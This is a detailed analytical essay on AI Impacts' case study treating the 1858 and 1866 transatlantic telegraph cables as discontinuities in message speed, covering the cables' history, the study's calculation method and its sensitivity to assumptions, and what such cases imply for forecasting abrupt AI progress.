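# The 1866 transatlantic cable as a discontinuity in message speed: the AI Impacts case study

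## What were the two cables, and what did AI Impacts say about them?

The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 were the first two lines to carry messages under the ocean between Europe and North America. Before 1858, every message crossed by ship. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, compared each cable with earlier progress in a February 2020 case study, *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. The study reports three abrupt jumps in message speed before 1929. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, equaled 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate, the 1858 cable 2,085 years, and the 1866 cable 1,335 years.

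Message speed here means the average speed, in knots, at which the fastest existing system could have carried a 140-character message (about 25 words) across the Atlantic, whether or not anyone sent one of that length. AI Impacts concedes that 140 characters is a somewhat arbitrary choice, but the length matters because every extra word took extra time on an early telegraph and didn't slow a letter carried by ship.

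One of the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) covers the cables. AI Impacts wanted to judge whether AI is likely to make a sudden leap, either in its progress toward human-level ability or in its effects on society. People disagree about a related question, whether AI takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, will be gradual or abrupt. AI Impacts thinks an abrupt change would arguably come sooner than people predicted, shift more power and be more dangerous. Past technologies can serve as a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to a new one to help predict it. The frequency of jumps in that set gives a base rate, a starting estimate that evidence about AI can raise or lower.

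AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean abrupt progress far above what the past trend would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. It calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The researchers treated the past trend as either linear (adding the same amount each year) or exponential (multiplying by the same factor each year), whichever seemed to fit.

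AI Impacts also made a subjective judgement about whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning that it looked like a clear break from a well-formed trend. Even a discontinuity of a great many years may not be robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities, including the two cables as separate entries. The list does not include Columbus's voyage, which represented a discontinuity of 1,465 years.

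### Ships, and the first attempts at a cable

Transatlantic mail was already getting faster before the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Laakso's *Across the Oceans* (2007), drawing on work by the historian Yrjö Kaukiainen, reports that the shortest delay for shipping news between New York and London fell from 23 days in 1820 to ten in 1860, largely because steamers replaced sailing ships. The fastest crossings took a little over a week. The historian Bruce Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2020) gives about ten days for urgent news from England to reach New York in the 1850s. A ship could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its news ahead by land telegraph, and newspapers and merchants paid well to get the news early.

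In January 1854, Cyrus Field, who had made a fortune in paper and knew almost nothing about telegraphy, met an engineer named Frederic Gisborne. Gisborne wanted to extend the land telegraph east to St. John's, Newfoundland, so that ships could hand over their news sooner. Field looked at a globe, saw that St. John's was already about a third of the way from New York to London, and decided to carry the line on to Ireland. That required a cable of nearly 2,000 miles, more than six times as long as any then in existence, laid in deeper water than anyone had tried.

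In 1856 Field founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in London with the young engineer Charles Bright and John Watkins Brett, whose company had laid the first cable across the English Channel. They raised £350,000 within weeks. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought the job would cost about £2 million, which Hunt notes was very close to the eventual total. The founders promised investors a working line by the following summer, ten months away, and Brett later admitted that this haste caused many of the troubles that followed.

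The cable snapped during two attempts to lay it in August 1857 and three more in June 1858. After the June failures the company's chairman wanted to sell the remaining cable and wind up the business. Field and his allies on the board argued that the cable would not survive another winter in storage and that the British and American navies were unlikely to lend their ships for a third summer, and they won the vote. On 29 July HMS Agamemnon and USS Niagara joined their halves of the cable in mid-ocean and steamed apart. On 5 August one ship reached Valentia in Ireland and the other reached Trinity Bay in Newfoundland. Hunt writes that hardly anyone had expected the attempt to succeed.

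### The 1858 cable at work

The cable was a copper conductor inside gutta-percha, a natural latex that kept the current from leaking into the sea. An operator sent pulses of current in at one end, and someone at the other end had to detect them. The company's electrician, a former surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, had designed relays to record the pulses on paper tape, but they hardly worked. The longest complete word the Irish station ever received entirely on a relay was "be". After several days the operators there switched to an instrument by the physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), in which a tiny mirror turned with the current and moved a spot of light across a screen. Early on 10 August they used it to receive the first readable words from Newfoundland, "Repeat, please."

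Six days later, Queen Victoria sent President James Buchanan the greeting that made the cable famous. It was 98 words long and took sixteen and a half hours, according to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* and many other accounts, including the source that AI Impacts quotes. That is about ten minutes a word.

But the sixteen-hour figure makes the cable seem slower than it was. Hunt found that Whitehouse, convinced of a fault in Valentia harbour, had sent an engineer that same day to haul up and inspect the cable, against the directors' orders. The work interrupted the Queen's message. The time spent sending it was far less than sixteen hours, although Hunt gives no corrected number.

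Buchanan's reply provides a second measurement, which Cookson gives as 143 words in ten hours, or about four minutes a word. Part of the difference probably comes from the direction of travel. Tests later placed the main fault 200 to 400 miles from the Irish end, and a leak does most harm to signals arriving at the end farther from it. Most of the current sent from Ireland escaped at the leak instead of continuing through the long stretch of wire beyond, while enough of the current from Newfoundland got past the leak to be readable in Ireland. The Newfoundland operators were also still using an ordinary needle instrument, whose needle moved about half a degree with each pulse.

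Even at the better rate, the cable was faster than a ship only for short messages. Grace calculates from the Queen's message that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. At the pace of Buchanan's reply, that threshold rises to somewhat over 3,000 words. A brief order, however, arrived much sooner by cable. On 31 August the British government used it to cancel the sailing from Canada of two regiments it no longer needed in India, which saved about £50,000.

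By then the insulation was failing. The cable had spent long periods in the sun and open air, which softened the gutta-percha, and a storm in June had tossed and kinked it on board ship. Whitehouse then drove it with induction coils that probably produced thousands of volts. Hunt concludes that these jolts most likely worsened a cable that was already faulty, whereas popular accounts tend to blame the coils alone.

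### How long did it last?

Published figures for how long the 1858 cable worked range from three to six weeks, and some end dates imply longer. Writers mostly agree on when the ships landed the cable but differ over what counts as working.

The cable carried intelligible messages for about three weeks, from 10 August, when readable signals began, to 1 September, after which Hunt reports only fitful, isolated words. Counting from the landing on 5 August gives the "month" that Grace and several popular histories mention. The six weeks in AI Impacts' case study come from a 2008 article by Mischa Schwartz in *IEEE Communications Magazine*. The passage that AI Impacts quotes gives no end date, but six weeks from the landing would end in mid-September, and 5G Technology World's *Tech Throwback Work Begins on the First Trans-Atlantic Telegraph Cable* dates the final failure to 18 September. *Cabot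 Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables*, a detailed online chronology, gives the latest date, 20 October, which would mean the cable lasted eleven weeks.

Hunt's dates deserve the most weight because he works from the company's records and the journal of an operator at the Irish station. They also help explain why other writers give later ones. Thomson and another engineer spent weeks in the autumn trying to revive the line and got a few brief signals, so a writer who counts until the last signal will give a date well after the last useful message. The best short answer is that the cable carried messages for about three weeks, within four weeks of the landing. The chronology gives a total of 732 messages, including any that got through later.

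Whether the 1858 cable lasted three weeks or six doesn't affect AI Impacts' measure of message speed, which is how fast a system could carry a message, regardless of how soon the system broke.

### Eight years without a cable

After the failure, the fastest route was again a steamer combined with land telegraph. People found ways to speed it up. *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables* describes a chartered boat that collected barrels of mail that passing steamers threw overboard off Cape Race, Newfoundland, so that the news could go ahead by telegraph. The scheme lasted until 1866.

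In Grace's reading, most of the delay before the next cable seems to have come from a lack of support. Field kept asking for money. According to American Heritage's *Words Under Water*, by the end of the American Civil War he had raised £50,000 in England towards a second cable and secured the Great Eastern, then the largest ship in the world, to lay it.

The Great Eastern sailed from Ireland in the summer of 1865 and got about two thirds of the way. The crew were hauling a section of cable back aboard to examine a minor fault when it snapped and sank, two days short of Newfoundland. According to Osborne's *In the Atlantic, the latest effort to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable*, they had laid 1,186 miles and had 606 to go. They tried repeatedly to hook the cable from the sea bed, but ran short of fuel, marked the place and left. The loss was less discouraging than the earlier ones because,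 in the view of the IET, a British engineering institution, the voyage had shown that the new cable was far more reliable and that the ship could lay it.

The Atlantic Telegraph Company issued new shares to pay for another attempt, but the issue turned out to be unlawful, so the promoters formed the Anglo-American Telegraph Company to raise the capital, according to *History of the Atlantic Telegraph*. Naval Gazing (2026) describes a second voyage that took two weeks and was much less eventful than the first, with a brief tangle in one of the cable tanks as its main incident. On 27 July 1866 the Great Eastern appeared off Heart's Content, Newfoundland, and telegrams were crossing the ocean in less than a day.

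The ship then went back for the cable it had lost. The submarine cable trade magazine SubTel Forum recounts some thirty attempts before the crew brought the broken end aboard on 2 September. They spliced on 600 nautical miles of new cable and landed it at Heart's Content on 8 September, completing a second connection six weeks after the first lasting one. The 1866 cable stayed in use until faster ones replaced it in 1869 and 1873.

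How much of this depended on Field is debatable. British firms made the cable, British engineers and physicists learned how to work it, and British investors bought most of the shares. Americans bought only 27 of the 88 shares Field had set aside for them in 1856, and he took the rest himself. American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* credits the feat almost entirely to his perseverance, which is too generous, at least for the engineering. But he did help to force the vote for one more attempt in the summer of 1858, and he went out to raise money again after the loss of 1865. Grace cautiously suggests that one person's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years but made little difference to the size of either jump.

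Field seems to have led every attempt, over the same stretch of ocean. Grace describes the laying of the cable as a single effort that failed many times before it succeeded, and counts the month of service in 1858 among the failures. By that description, the project succeeded once, in 1866, but AI Impacts credits it with two large, robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate.

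## How does AI Impacts get 1,335 years for the 1866 cable?

AI Impacts divided the 1866 cable's gain in message speed by the average yearly gain between 1841 and 1858, then subtracted the eight years that had passed since 1858. The result depends heavily on the speed recorded for each system, the trend's starting year and the shape of the trend. With an exponential trend instead of a linear one, the same speeds give about 12 years.

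### What the metric measures

For ships, AI Impacts uses the average speed of the fastest port-to-port crossing. It ignores how long an ordinary message took. In August 1856, the steamer Persia set the last record before the 1858 cable, running from New York to Liverpool in just under nine days at 14.15 knots. A real dispatch took longer, and Cookson puts it at perhaps twelve days by the best combination of inland telegraph and fast steamer.

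A cable's speed in knots is the distance divided by the time needed to get the whole message through. AI Impacts puts the 1858 cable at 455 knots and the 1866 cable at 35,381. At those speeds, a message would cross roughly 2,000 nautical miles in about four hours 24 minutes on the 1858 cable and just under three and a half minutes on the 1866 cable. Almost all of that time was spent sending the letters one after another.

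AI Impacts uses speed instead of crossing time partly because ships took different routes. Some record crossings ended at Halifax and others at New York, so their times are not directly comparable. Dividing distance by time roughly corrects for this. AI Impacts generally uses the route a ship followed and doesn't estimate how fast it could have gone on a better one.

The metric also leaves out systems that worked only over land, such as the semaphore telegraph, a chain of towers within sight of one another. AI Impacts expected this narrow scope to make a discontinuity more likely.

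### Where the speeds come from

The case study looks for jumps only in 1492–1493 and 1841–1928. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* explains the gap between those periods. The two studies share their early data because messages and passengers crossed on the same ships until 1858. The fastest crossings the researchers could find for the gap came from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. Only three of those voyages set records, and they were so much faster than the rest that AI Impacts suspected data errors or unusual ships. Other kinds of ship may well have been faster still, but AI Impacts had no data on them, so it didn't look for jumps in those years.

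The data are much better from 1841. AI Impacts took its ship speeds up to 1909 from Wikipedia's page on the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular Atlantic service. Shipping lines seem to have wanted the title, and new records came often. AI Impacts thinks these records are probably fairly accurate and complete for passenger steamships, though it can't rule out that some other type of ship was faster. The message data came from various online sources, which the researchers did not vet thoroughly.

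The speed of the 1858 cable is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. At that speed, 25 words take about four and a quarter hours, which is consistent with the usual timing of the Queen's message, but that timing includes the interruption for work on the cable. Buchanan's reply went about 2.4 times as fast, which would put the 1858 cable at roughly 1,100 knots. The higher figure seems more appropriate for a metric based on the fastest speed a system could reach.

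### How the method turns knots into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019, after an effort to make the case studies more consistent with one another. For each new record, the researchers did the following:

1. They chose the stretch of earlier data that seemed to form the current trend, and judged whether it was linear or exponential.
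2. They took the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch, without fitting a line through the points in between.
3. They divided the new gain by that rate, which converts the gain into years of progress.
4. They subtracted the years that had passed since the last record.

For a linear trend, the whole calculation is:

rate = (last record − first record) ÷ years between them

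discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps late progress from counting as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a century and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

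The first step requires the most judgement. AI Impacts tends to treat a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upward, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. The researchers reconsidered the trend at each new record, but generally recognized a new, faster trend only at its third point, after two big jumps in a row.

This rule greatly affects the 1866 figure. The 1858 cable was only one jump, so the trend leading up to 1866 still begins in 1841, and the steamships' slow progress lowers its average rate. If the trend had begun with the Persia's record in 1856, the rate would have been about 220 knots a year and the 1866 jump about 150 years.

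### The calculation for each cable

AI Impacts lists the speeds and dates in a summary spreadsheet linked from its main page on discontinuities. The trend starts in August 1841 with the Cunard steamer Britannia, which crossed from Halifax to Liverpool at 10.98 knots. By August 1856 the Persia had raised the record to 14.15 knots, a gain of 3.17 knots in fifteen years, or 0.2113 knots a year.

The 1858 cable then raised the record by 440.6 knots. At 0.2113 knots a year, that gain would have taken 2,085 years. Subtracting the two years since the Persia's crossing leaves a discontinuity of 2,083 years.

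The previous record before the 1866 cable was the 1858 cable's 455 knots. Message speed rose by about 444 knots in the seventeen years from 1841 to 1858, an average of about 26.12 knots a year, which is more than 120 times the average rate before the 1858 cable. The 1866 cable added 34,926 knots, or about 1,337 years of progress at the new rate. Subtracting the eight years between the two cables gives 1,329.

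Anyone repeating this calculation from the spreadsheet should use the actual months, August 1858 and July 1866. The sheet shows the cable years as 1859 and 1867, apparently because it rounds them for display. A trend that ends in 1859 gives about 1,360 years instead of 1,335.

The spreadsheet gives 2,083 years for the 1858 cable and 1,329 for the 1866 cable, slightly less than the 2,085 and 1,335 in the case study, which AI Impacts last updated in April 2020. The published figures may leave out the final subtraction. Before that step, the result is exactly 2,085 for the 1858 cable and within two years of 1,335 for the 1866 cable. AI Impacts says the collection probably contains many minor errors, and these differences of less than one percent are too small to matter.

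Doubt about the speed of the 1858 cable matters much more. If that speed was 1,100 knots instead of 455, the 1858 jump grows to about 5,100 years. The 1866 jump shrinks to about 530 years, mostly because a faster 1858 cable makes the trend before 1866 steeper. Both would still be large discontinuities.

### How much the shape of the trend matters

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios of speeds (or, equivalently, differences between their logarithms):

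discontinuity = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ yearly growth in ln(speed) − years since the last record

Between 1841 and August 1858, the record for message speed rose about 41-fold, or 24.5% a year. The 1866 cable raised it another 78-fold. At 24.5% a year, that increase would have taken about 20 years, and eight had passed, so the discontinuity is about 12 years. For the 1858 cable, the earlier growth rate is only 1.7% a year. The record rose 32-fold, which would have taken about 205 years at that rate, so subtracting the time that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about 203 years.

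The spreadsheet doesn't list these two exponential results separately, but they can be calculated from its speeds and dates. It lists averages of the linear and exponential results, with weights of 0.65 for the linear trend and 0.35 for the exponential. The published figures use only the linear trend, which has the greater weight.

| Size of the jump, in years | 1858 cable | 1866 cable |
|---|---|---|
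| Linear trend | 2,083 | 1,329 |
| Exponential trend (derived from the spreadsheet's speeds and dates) | about 203 | about 12 |
| Weighted arithmetic average | 1,425 | 868 |
| Weighted geometric average | 923 | 254 |

The geometric average is lower because it works with ratios, so one very small result reduces it much more. The 1866 jump is still a large discontinuity by this average, but the exponential trend alone puts it barely above the ten-year minimum for a moderate one. If the 1858 cable's speed is taken as 1,100 knots, the exponential result falls to about five years, and the 1866 cable no longer counts as a discontinuity by that trend.

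The linear results also depend on measuring speed instead of time. An exponential trend gives the same answer for both, because halving the time doubles the speed, but a linear trend does not. If the metric were the hours needed to carry the message a fixed distance, the 1858 jump would be about 48 years. The 1866 jump would disappear, because only about four hours were left to save by August 1858 and the average saving since 1841 had been about ten hours a year.

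A straight line through those times would reach zero in January 1859. That makes it a poor model, so this is no reason to prefer hours. Still, the two cables equal more than a thousand years of progress only if the trend is linear and the unit is speed.

### Why a linear trend, and why "robust"?

For the 1858 cable, a linear trend is easy to defend. The steamship records rose by only three knots in fifteen years, and over such a small range a straight line and an exponential curve are almost the same. In July 1849, about halfway through, the line gives 12.7 knots and the curve 12.6, while the actual record was 12.4. AI Impacts' rule for ambiguous cases would arguably favor the exponential curve, but the 1858 jump is large either way.

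The choice is harder to defend for the 1866 cable, because the trend now consists of about a dozen ship records followed by a single cable. The actual record in August 1856 was 14 knots, but a straight line from 1841 to 1858 gives about 400 knots for that date, and an exponential curve gives about 290. The spreadsheet uses the same starting point and the same weight of 0.35 for both cables, which suggests that the researchers extended the steamships' linear trend to include the 1858 cable. That would fit their practice of not starting a new trend after one jump.

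AI Impacts used its judgement of robustness to set aside cases where sparse or erratic data should have left people unsure what to expect. In the spreadsheet, it marks both cables as clear, impressive jumps but gives no reasons.

For the 1866 cable, a likely reason is that it was far faster than either trend predicted. Extended to July 1866, a linear trend gives about 660 knots and an exponential one about 2,600. The cable reached 35,381 knots, more than thirteen times the higher prediction. The jump equals only 12 years of progress on the exponential trend because that trend is so steep, and almost all of its steepness comes from the 1858 cable. The ship records are good evidence of how fast ships were improving, but the researchers had only one data point for how fast cables were improving.

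AI Impacts did not accept Columbus's second voyage as a robust discontinuity. The voyage averaged 5.8 knots, but the trend before it has only two points, the minimum the method allows: an estimate of 2.72 knots for the year 999, and 3.29 knots for Columbus's first voyage in 1492. According to the spreadsheet, AI Impacts rejected it because the trend was too short and nobody was trying to improve the speed.

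AI Impacts also doubts that technology explains much of the 1493 jump. Crossing times varied by chance, the crew had learned from the first voyage, and on the second voyage they landed where they intended to. If there had been a longer history of crossings, the slow first voyage might never have been a record.

AI Impacts calculated the 1,465 years for that voyage from an exponential trend, to which it gave a weight of 0.51. The three published jumps therefore do not all use the same kind of trend. If all three used exponential trends, they would be 1,465, about 203 and about 12 years. If all three used linear trends, they would be about 2,170, 2,083 and 1,329 years.

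## Should the 1866 cable count separately from the 1858 cable?

The 1866 cable should count separately as a speed record. It carried a 25-word message about 78 times as fast as the 1858 cable, far above any reasonable extension of the earlier trend. It is weaker as a second example of a technological leap, because it used the same approach as the first cable and most of its advantage came from that cable's faults. If the 1858 cable had worked as well under the sea as it did in tests on land, the 1866 jump would have been about 100 years of progress or less.

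### Why signals blur in a long cable

A pulse of current sent along a bare wire on poles arrives almost as sharp as it left. In the early 1850s telegraphers noticed that pulses came out of submarine cables late and smeared, and ran together if the operator sent them quickly. The physicist Michael Faraday soon traced this to capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. In *Lord Cable*, Hunt (2004) compares a submarine cable to a long tubular capacitor. The copper has to fill with charge before a steady current can flow, and that charge must drain away before the next pulse can arrive cleanly.

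William Thomson worked out the mathematics in 1854, using equations for the flow of heat. A pulse spreads along a cable much as heat spreads along an iron rod. The delay before a detectable current reaches the far end is proportional to the cable's total resistance times its total capacitance. Both grow with length, so for a cable of length l, with resistance r and capacitance c per mile:

delay ∝ (r × l) × (c × l) = r × c × l²

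This is the "law of squares". A cable twice as long has four times the delay.

Thomson applied the law to a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, which carried no more than five words a minute. A similar cable across the Atlantic would be six times as long and therefore 36 times as slow, or about seven minutes a word. A thicker cable would be faster, because if the copper and the gutta-percha both grow in proportion, the resistance falls and the capacitance per mile stays the same. But matching even the Black Sea line's speed would take a cable six times as thick, with 36 times as much material in every mile.

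Wildman Whitehouse called the law of squares "a fiction of the schools". He measured a delay of 0.79 seconds through 498 miles of wire and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. The second delay was 1.8 times as long as the first, but the law predicts 4.2 times. Thomson replied that the simple law held only for certain ways of sending and detecting a pulse, and that his full theory agreed with Whitehouse's measurements.

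Thomson also conceded that he had been too pessimistic. The Black Sea operators had used badly chosen and adjusted instruments, so their line was a poor guide to what a cable could do. According to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, he calculated in 1856 that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry 17 letters a minute, or a little under three words, which was enough for 200 twenty-word messages a day.

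### How much of the gain came from better engineering?

The core of the 1858 cable had 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile, inside gutta-percha three-eighths of an inch across. Field, Brett and an iron dealer settled on this design within ten days and did not ask for electrical tests. The company's engineer, Charles Bright, later said he had wanted 392 pounds of copper and 50% more gutta-percha, but the company refused, largely because of the cost.

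After the 1858 cable failed, the company promised to build the next one to scientific specifications. Its 1865 cable was thicker, and Grace reports that the successful 1866 cable weighed about twice as much as the first. The Engineer's *September 1865 the failure of the Atlantic telegraph cable* describes the 1865 core as seven strands of very pure copper under four layers of gutta-percha, compared with three layers on the 1858 core.

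The purity of the copper affected how well the cable conducted. In 1857 Thomson found that wire from one manufacturer conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, although everyone had assumed that all copper conducted equally well. He persuaded the company to test the wire for the extra cable it ordered that autumn, which raised the price from £40 to £42 a mile. By then, more than 2,000 miles of the cable had already been made with untested wire.

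Manufacturers also needed a common way to measure what they were making. Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* says the 1858 failure and the official inquiry that followed gave an important push to reliable electrical standards. In 1861, Thomson and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin prompted the British Association to form a committee, which devised a connected system of units and built standard resistance coils. Whitehouse had owned no such coils in 1858, and he could only guess where the fault he suspected in the cable was.

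Sensitive detection predates the 1866 cable. The Irish station was already using Thomson's mirror instrument in 1858, and it could read very weak currents, so operators did not need Whitehouse's high-voltage coils. The Newfoundland station did not adopt the instrument until 22 August. It then reported "signals beautiful", but the cable was already damaged.

A thicker core can explain only a small part of the 78-fold gain. By a rough estimate from the dimensions Hunt gives, the core in Bright's rejected design would have had a little over a quarter of the 1858 core's resistance and perhaps 40 percent more capacitance, so it could have carried signals about 2.7 times as fast. Better copper might account for a further factor of less than two.

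Most of the remaining gain in speed came from having a cable that wasn't leaking and a settled method of operating it. AI Impacts' speeds are equivalent to one word every ten and a half minutes in 1858 and 7.4 words a minute in 1866. But the 1858 cable had carried messages much faster before it was laid. In early 1858 Whitehouse reported four words a minute through its full length, using abbreviations. J. N. Hearder, a Plymouth electrician who watched many of the trials, thought the real rate was closer to one word a minute, which is still about ten times the pace of the Queen's message.

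The table applies AI Impacts' linear method to several possible speeds for the first cable. Apart from the first row, the figures are illustrative calculations and not AI Impacts' results.

| Assumed rate of the 1858 cable | Message speed in 1858 | Size of the 1866 jump |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's message, as timed | 455 knots | 1,329 years |
| One word a minute (Hearder, on land) | 4,800 knots | about 100 years |
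| Just under three words a minute (Thomson's estimate) | 13,300 knots | about 20 years |
| Four words a minute (Whitehouse, on land) | 19,200 knots | about 6 years |

AI Impacts measures what real systems could do, so by its own rules it is right to use the speed of the damaged 1858 cable. Still, the size of the 1866 jump depends mostly on how badly that cable worked.

### One breakthrough or two?

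AI Impacts' own researchers seem to have noticed the difference between the two cables. In their spreadsheet, they scored each development from 0 to 5 on whether it was a fundamentally new approach. They gave the 1858 cable a 5, the same score as nuclear weapons, and the 1866 cable a 1.

Counting the 1866 cable separately may also be inconsistent with how Grace treats the pyramids. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, is on Grace's list of large, robust discontinuities. The Meidum Pyramid followed about 40 years later and beat its height by an amount equal to 1,074 years of earlier progress, but Grace does not call that jump robust, because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser. The same objection applies to the 1866 cable, which came eight years after a cable that had carried messages for only about three weeks.

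The two cases differ in scale. The Meidum Pyramid was about 50% taller than Djoser's, while the 1866 cable's gain was 78-fold, which is hard to attribute to uncertainty about the trend. That seems a fair reason to treat the cable differently, but it again depends on the 455 knots. The gain would have been about 2.7-fold over a sound first cable running at the rate Thomson expected.

The promoters had good reason to present the work as one continuous effort. *Redeeming Failure* (Hunt, 2020) describes how they argued after 1858 that the cable had failed because of a series of correctable errors, and that the task itself was possible. The 1866 cable proved them right, but that would make it the 1858 project with the errors corrected.

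The public did not find that argument convincing at first. Investors had greeted the 1858 landing as a breakthrough, and the company's £1,000 shares rose from £340 to more than £900 overnight. The collapse then damaged the reputation of ocean telegraphy. The 1866 cable showed that a cable across an ocean could last, which the first had left in doubt. That is a good reason to treat 1866 as an important date, but message speed doesn't measure durability.

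### Leaving the 1858 cable out

Someone who thinks the 1858 cable's three weeks of faulty service should not count can leave it out and compare the 1866 cable directly with the steamships. The result is a single jump of about 167,000 years on a linear trend, or about 450 years on an exponential one. These figures are also illustrations that AI Impacts did not publish.

The linear calculation uses the steamships' average gain from 1841 to 1856, 0.2113 knots a year:

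(35,381 − 14.15) ÷ 0.2113 − 10 ≈ 167,000 years

On the exponential trend, the steamship record had been growing by 1.7 percent a year. The 1866 cable was about 2,500 times as fast as the Persia, an increase that would have taken about 463 years at that rate, and ten of those years had passed.

Removing the 1858 cable makes the total much larger than the sum of the two linear jumps in the spreadsheet, which is only about 3,400 years. This is because the 1858 cable made the trend before 1866 much steeper. Without it, every knot of increase is converted to years at the slow rate at which steamships had improved.

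Steamships gaining a fifth of a knot a year were never going to reach 35,381 knots, so the linear trend's 167,000 years is a poor measure of how far ahead of its time the cable was. The other trend's 450 years is more credible. On either trend, leaving out the 1858 cable replaces two entries with one very large jump and moves the date to 1866.

Each cable's share of the total progress depends on how the gain in speed is measured. The 1858 cable supplied just over 1 percent of the gain between the Persia and the 1866 cable in knots, but about 44 percent in ratios.

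### Longer messages

AI Impacts' choice of a 140-character message suits the cables fairly well. Thomson based his 1856 estimate on 20-word messages, which suggests that the people planning the cable expected messages of similar length.

The 1858 cable quickly loses its advantage as messages get longer. The times below use the Persia's record crossing and the rates implied by AI Impacts' speeds.

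| Length of message | Steamship | 1858 cable | 1866 cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 9 days | 4.4 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| 1,000 words | 9 days | 7 days | 2.3 hours |
| 5,000 words | 9 days | 37 days | 11 hours |

For messages longer than Grace's threshold of roughly 1,400 words, the 1858 cable would not have set a record, so the whole jump occurs in 1866. A ship would have delivered a 5,000-word message sooner than the 1858 cable, even if the cable had run at the faster pace of President Buchanan's reply. For a message of that length, the 1866 jump would be about 760 years on a linear trend and 140 on an exponential one. A ship would have beaten the 1866 cable only for messages of more than about 94,000 words, the length of a novel.

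Shortening the message hardly affects the 1866 result. Both cables send a five-word message five times as fast as a 25-word one, so the ratio between them is still 78 and the 1866 jump is still about 1,300 years. The case for two separate jumps in message speed therefore holds only for fairly short messages, which were the ones people had most reason to telegraph.

### Bandwidth instead of speed

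Neither cable counts as a jump when performance is measured by bandwidth multiplied by distance, which combines how much information a system can carry per second with how far it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used this measure and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts added a note in January 2023 warning that the page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks they probably don't change the conclusion.

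The cables might not stand out on a rough measure that multiplies words per minute by miles. The Black Sea line scores about 1,500 and the 1858 cable only about 190 (or 480 at the pace of Buchanan's reply), which makes the first Atlantic cable a step backwards. The 1866 cable scores nearly 15,000, about ten times the Black Sea line, but land telegraphs could match it. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reports that the best American operators could sometimes handle 40 words a minute, and at that rate a line of about 370 miles would equal the 1866 cable. However, this measure ignores the main difficulty, which was crossing the ocean.

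Another reason this is weak evidence against a jump in 1866 is that the researchers read their data off a published graph that shows broad types of system and leaves out smaller improvements. They also judged that growth itself had been speeding up exponentially, and few developments look abrupt against such a steep trend. With an ordinary exponential trend, optical fiber would have counted as a jump of 27 years. Their separate series for total bandwidth across the Atlantic begins in 1956, so it covers neither telegraph cable.

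### What did users gain?

People waiting for news cared about the delay, which was already falling before the cables. Laakso reports Kaukiainen's figures for the number of days between a ship's arrival in a foreign port and the publication of that news in *Lloyd's List*, the London shipping newspaper, so they include the time news spent on land and waiting for a mail ship.

| Route to London | Shortest delay in 1820 | Shortest delay in 1860 |
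|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 days | 10 days |
| Barbados | 38 days | 20 days |
| Buenos Aires | 72 days | 40 days |
| Valparaíso | 109 days | 49 days |
| Calcutta | 128 days | 35 days |
| Bombay | 121 days | 25 days |

In 1860, before London had any direct telegraph to India, news from Bombay arrived 96 days sooner than it had in 1820. Faster ships were only part of the reason. Governments and companies also set up regular sailings, railways and mail connections, none of which would show up in a record for the fastest Atlantic crossing.

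The New York figures allow a rough test of the 1866 cable by message delay, a measure that users would have recognized. If the cable cut the delay from ten days to one, that would equal about 22 years of progress at the average 1820–1860 pace on a linear trend, and a little over 100 years on an exponential one, after subtracting the years since 1860. The 1866 cable still looks abrupt, though far less so than when speed is measured in knots. This measure also shows only one jump, because the 1858 cable started and stopped working between 1820 and 1860 and did not affect the 1860 delay.

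Laakso's account of business correspondence shows that the gain was uneven. Newspapers competed to get the latest news first. Merchants also wanted prices quickly, but they had to reply, place orders and exchange documents as well. The bill of lading, which confirmed that goods had shipped, and the bill of exchange, which was used to pay for them, still went by sea, so a merchant could learn the price of cotton by telegraph and then have to wait for the steamer to complete the deal. For that kind of business, a cable that worked steadily in both directions was much more useful than the 1858 one, whose signals operators in Newfoundland could barely read for most of the short time it worked.

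According to PBS, the 1866 cable carried only about 50 messages a day shortly after it opened. Running day and night at 7.4 words a minute, it could have carried more than 400 messages of 25 words a day. An undamaged cable running at one word a minute, the rate Hearder credited to the 1858 cable on land, could have carried 57.

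## What can the case say about an abrupt jump in AI?

AI Impacts wanted its case studies to supply a base rate for AI. Two cables are too few for that, but the whole collection gives a rough figure, and individual cases can show what kinds of circumstances produce a jump.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in its 21 case studies and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. How common such jumps are depends on the unit used to measure their frequency.

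| Unit | Frequency of large, robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average per trend per year | about 0.1% |
| New data points in a trend | 1.4% |
| Share of a trend's total progress | 14% |

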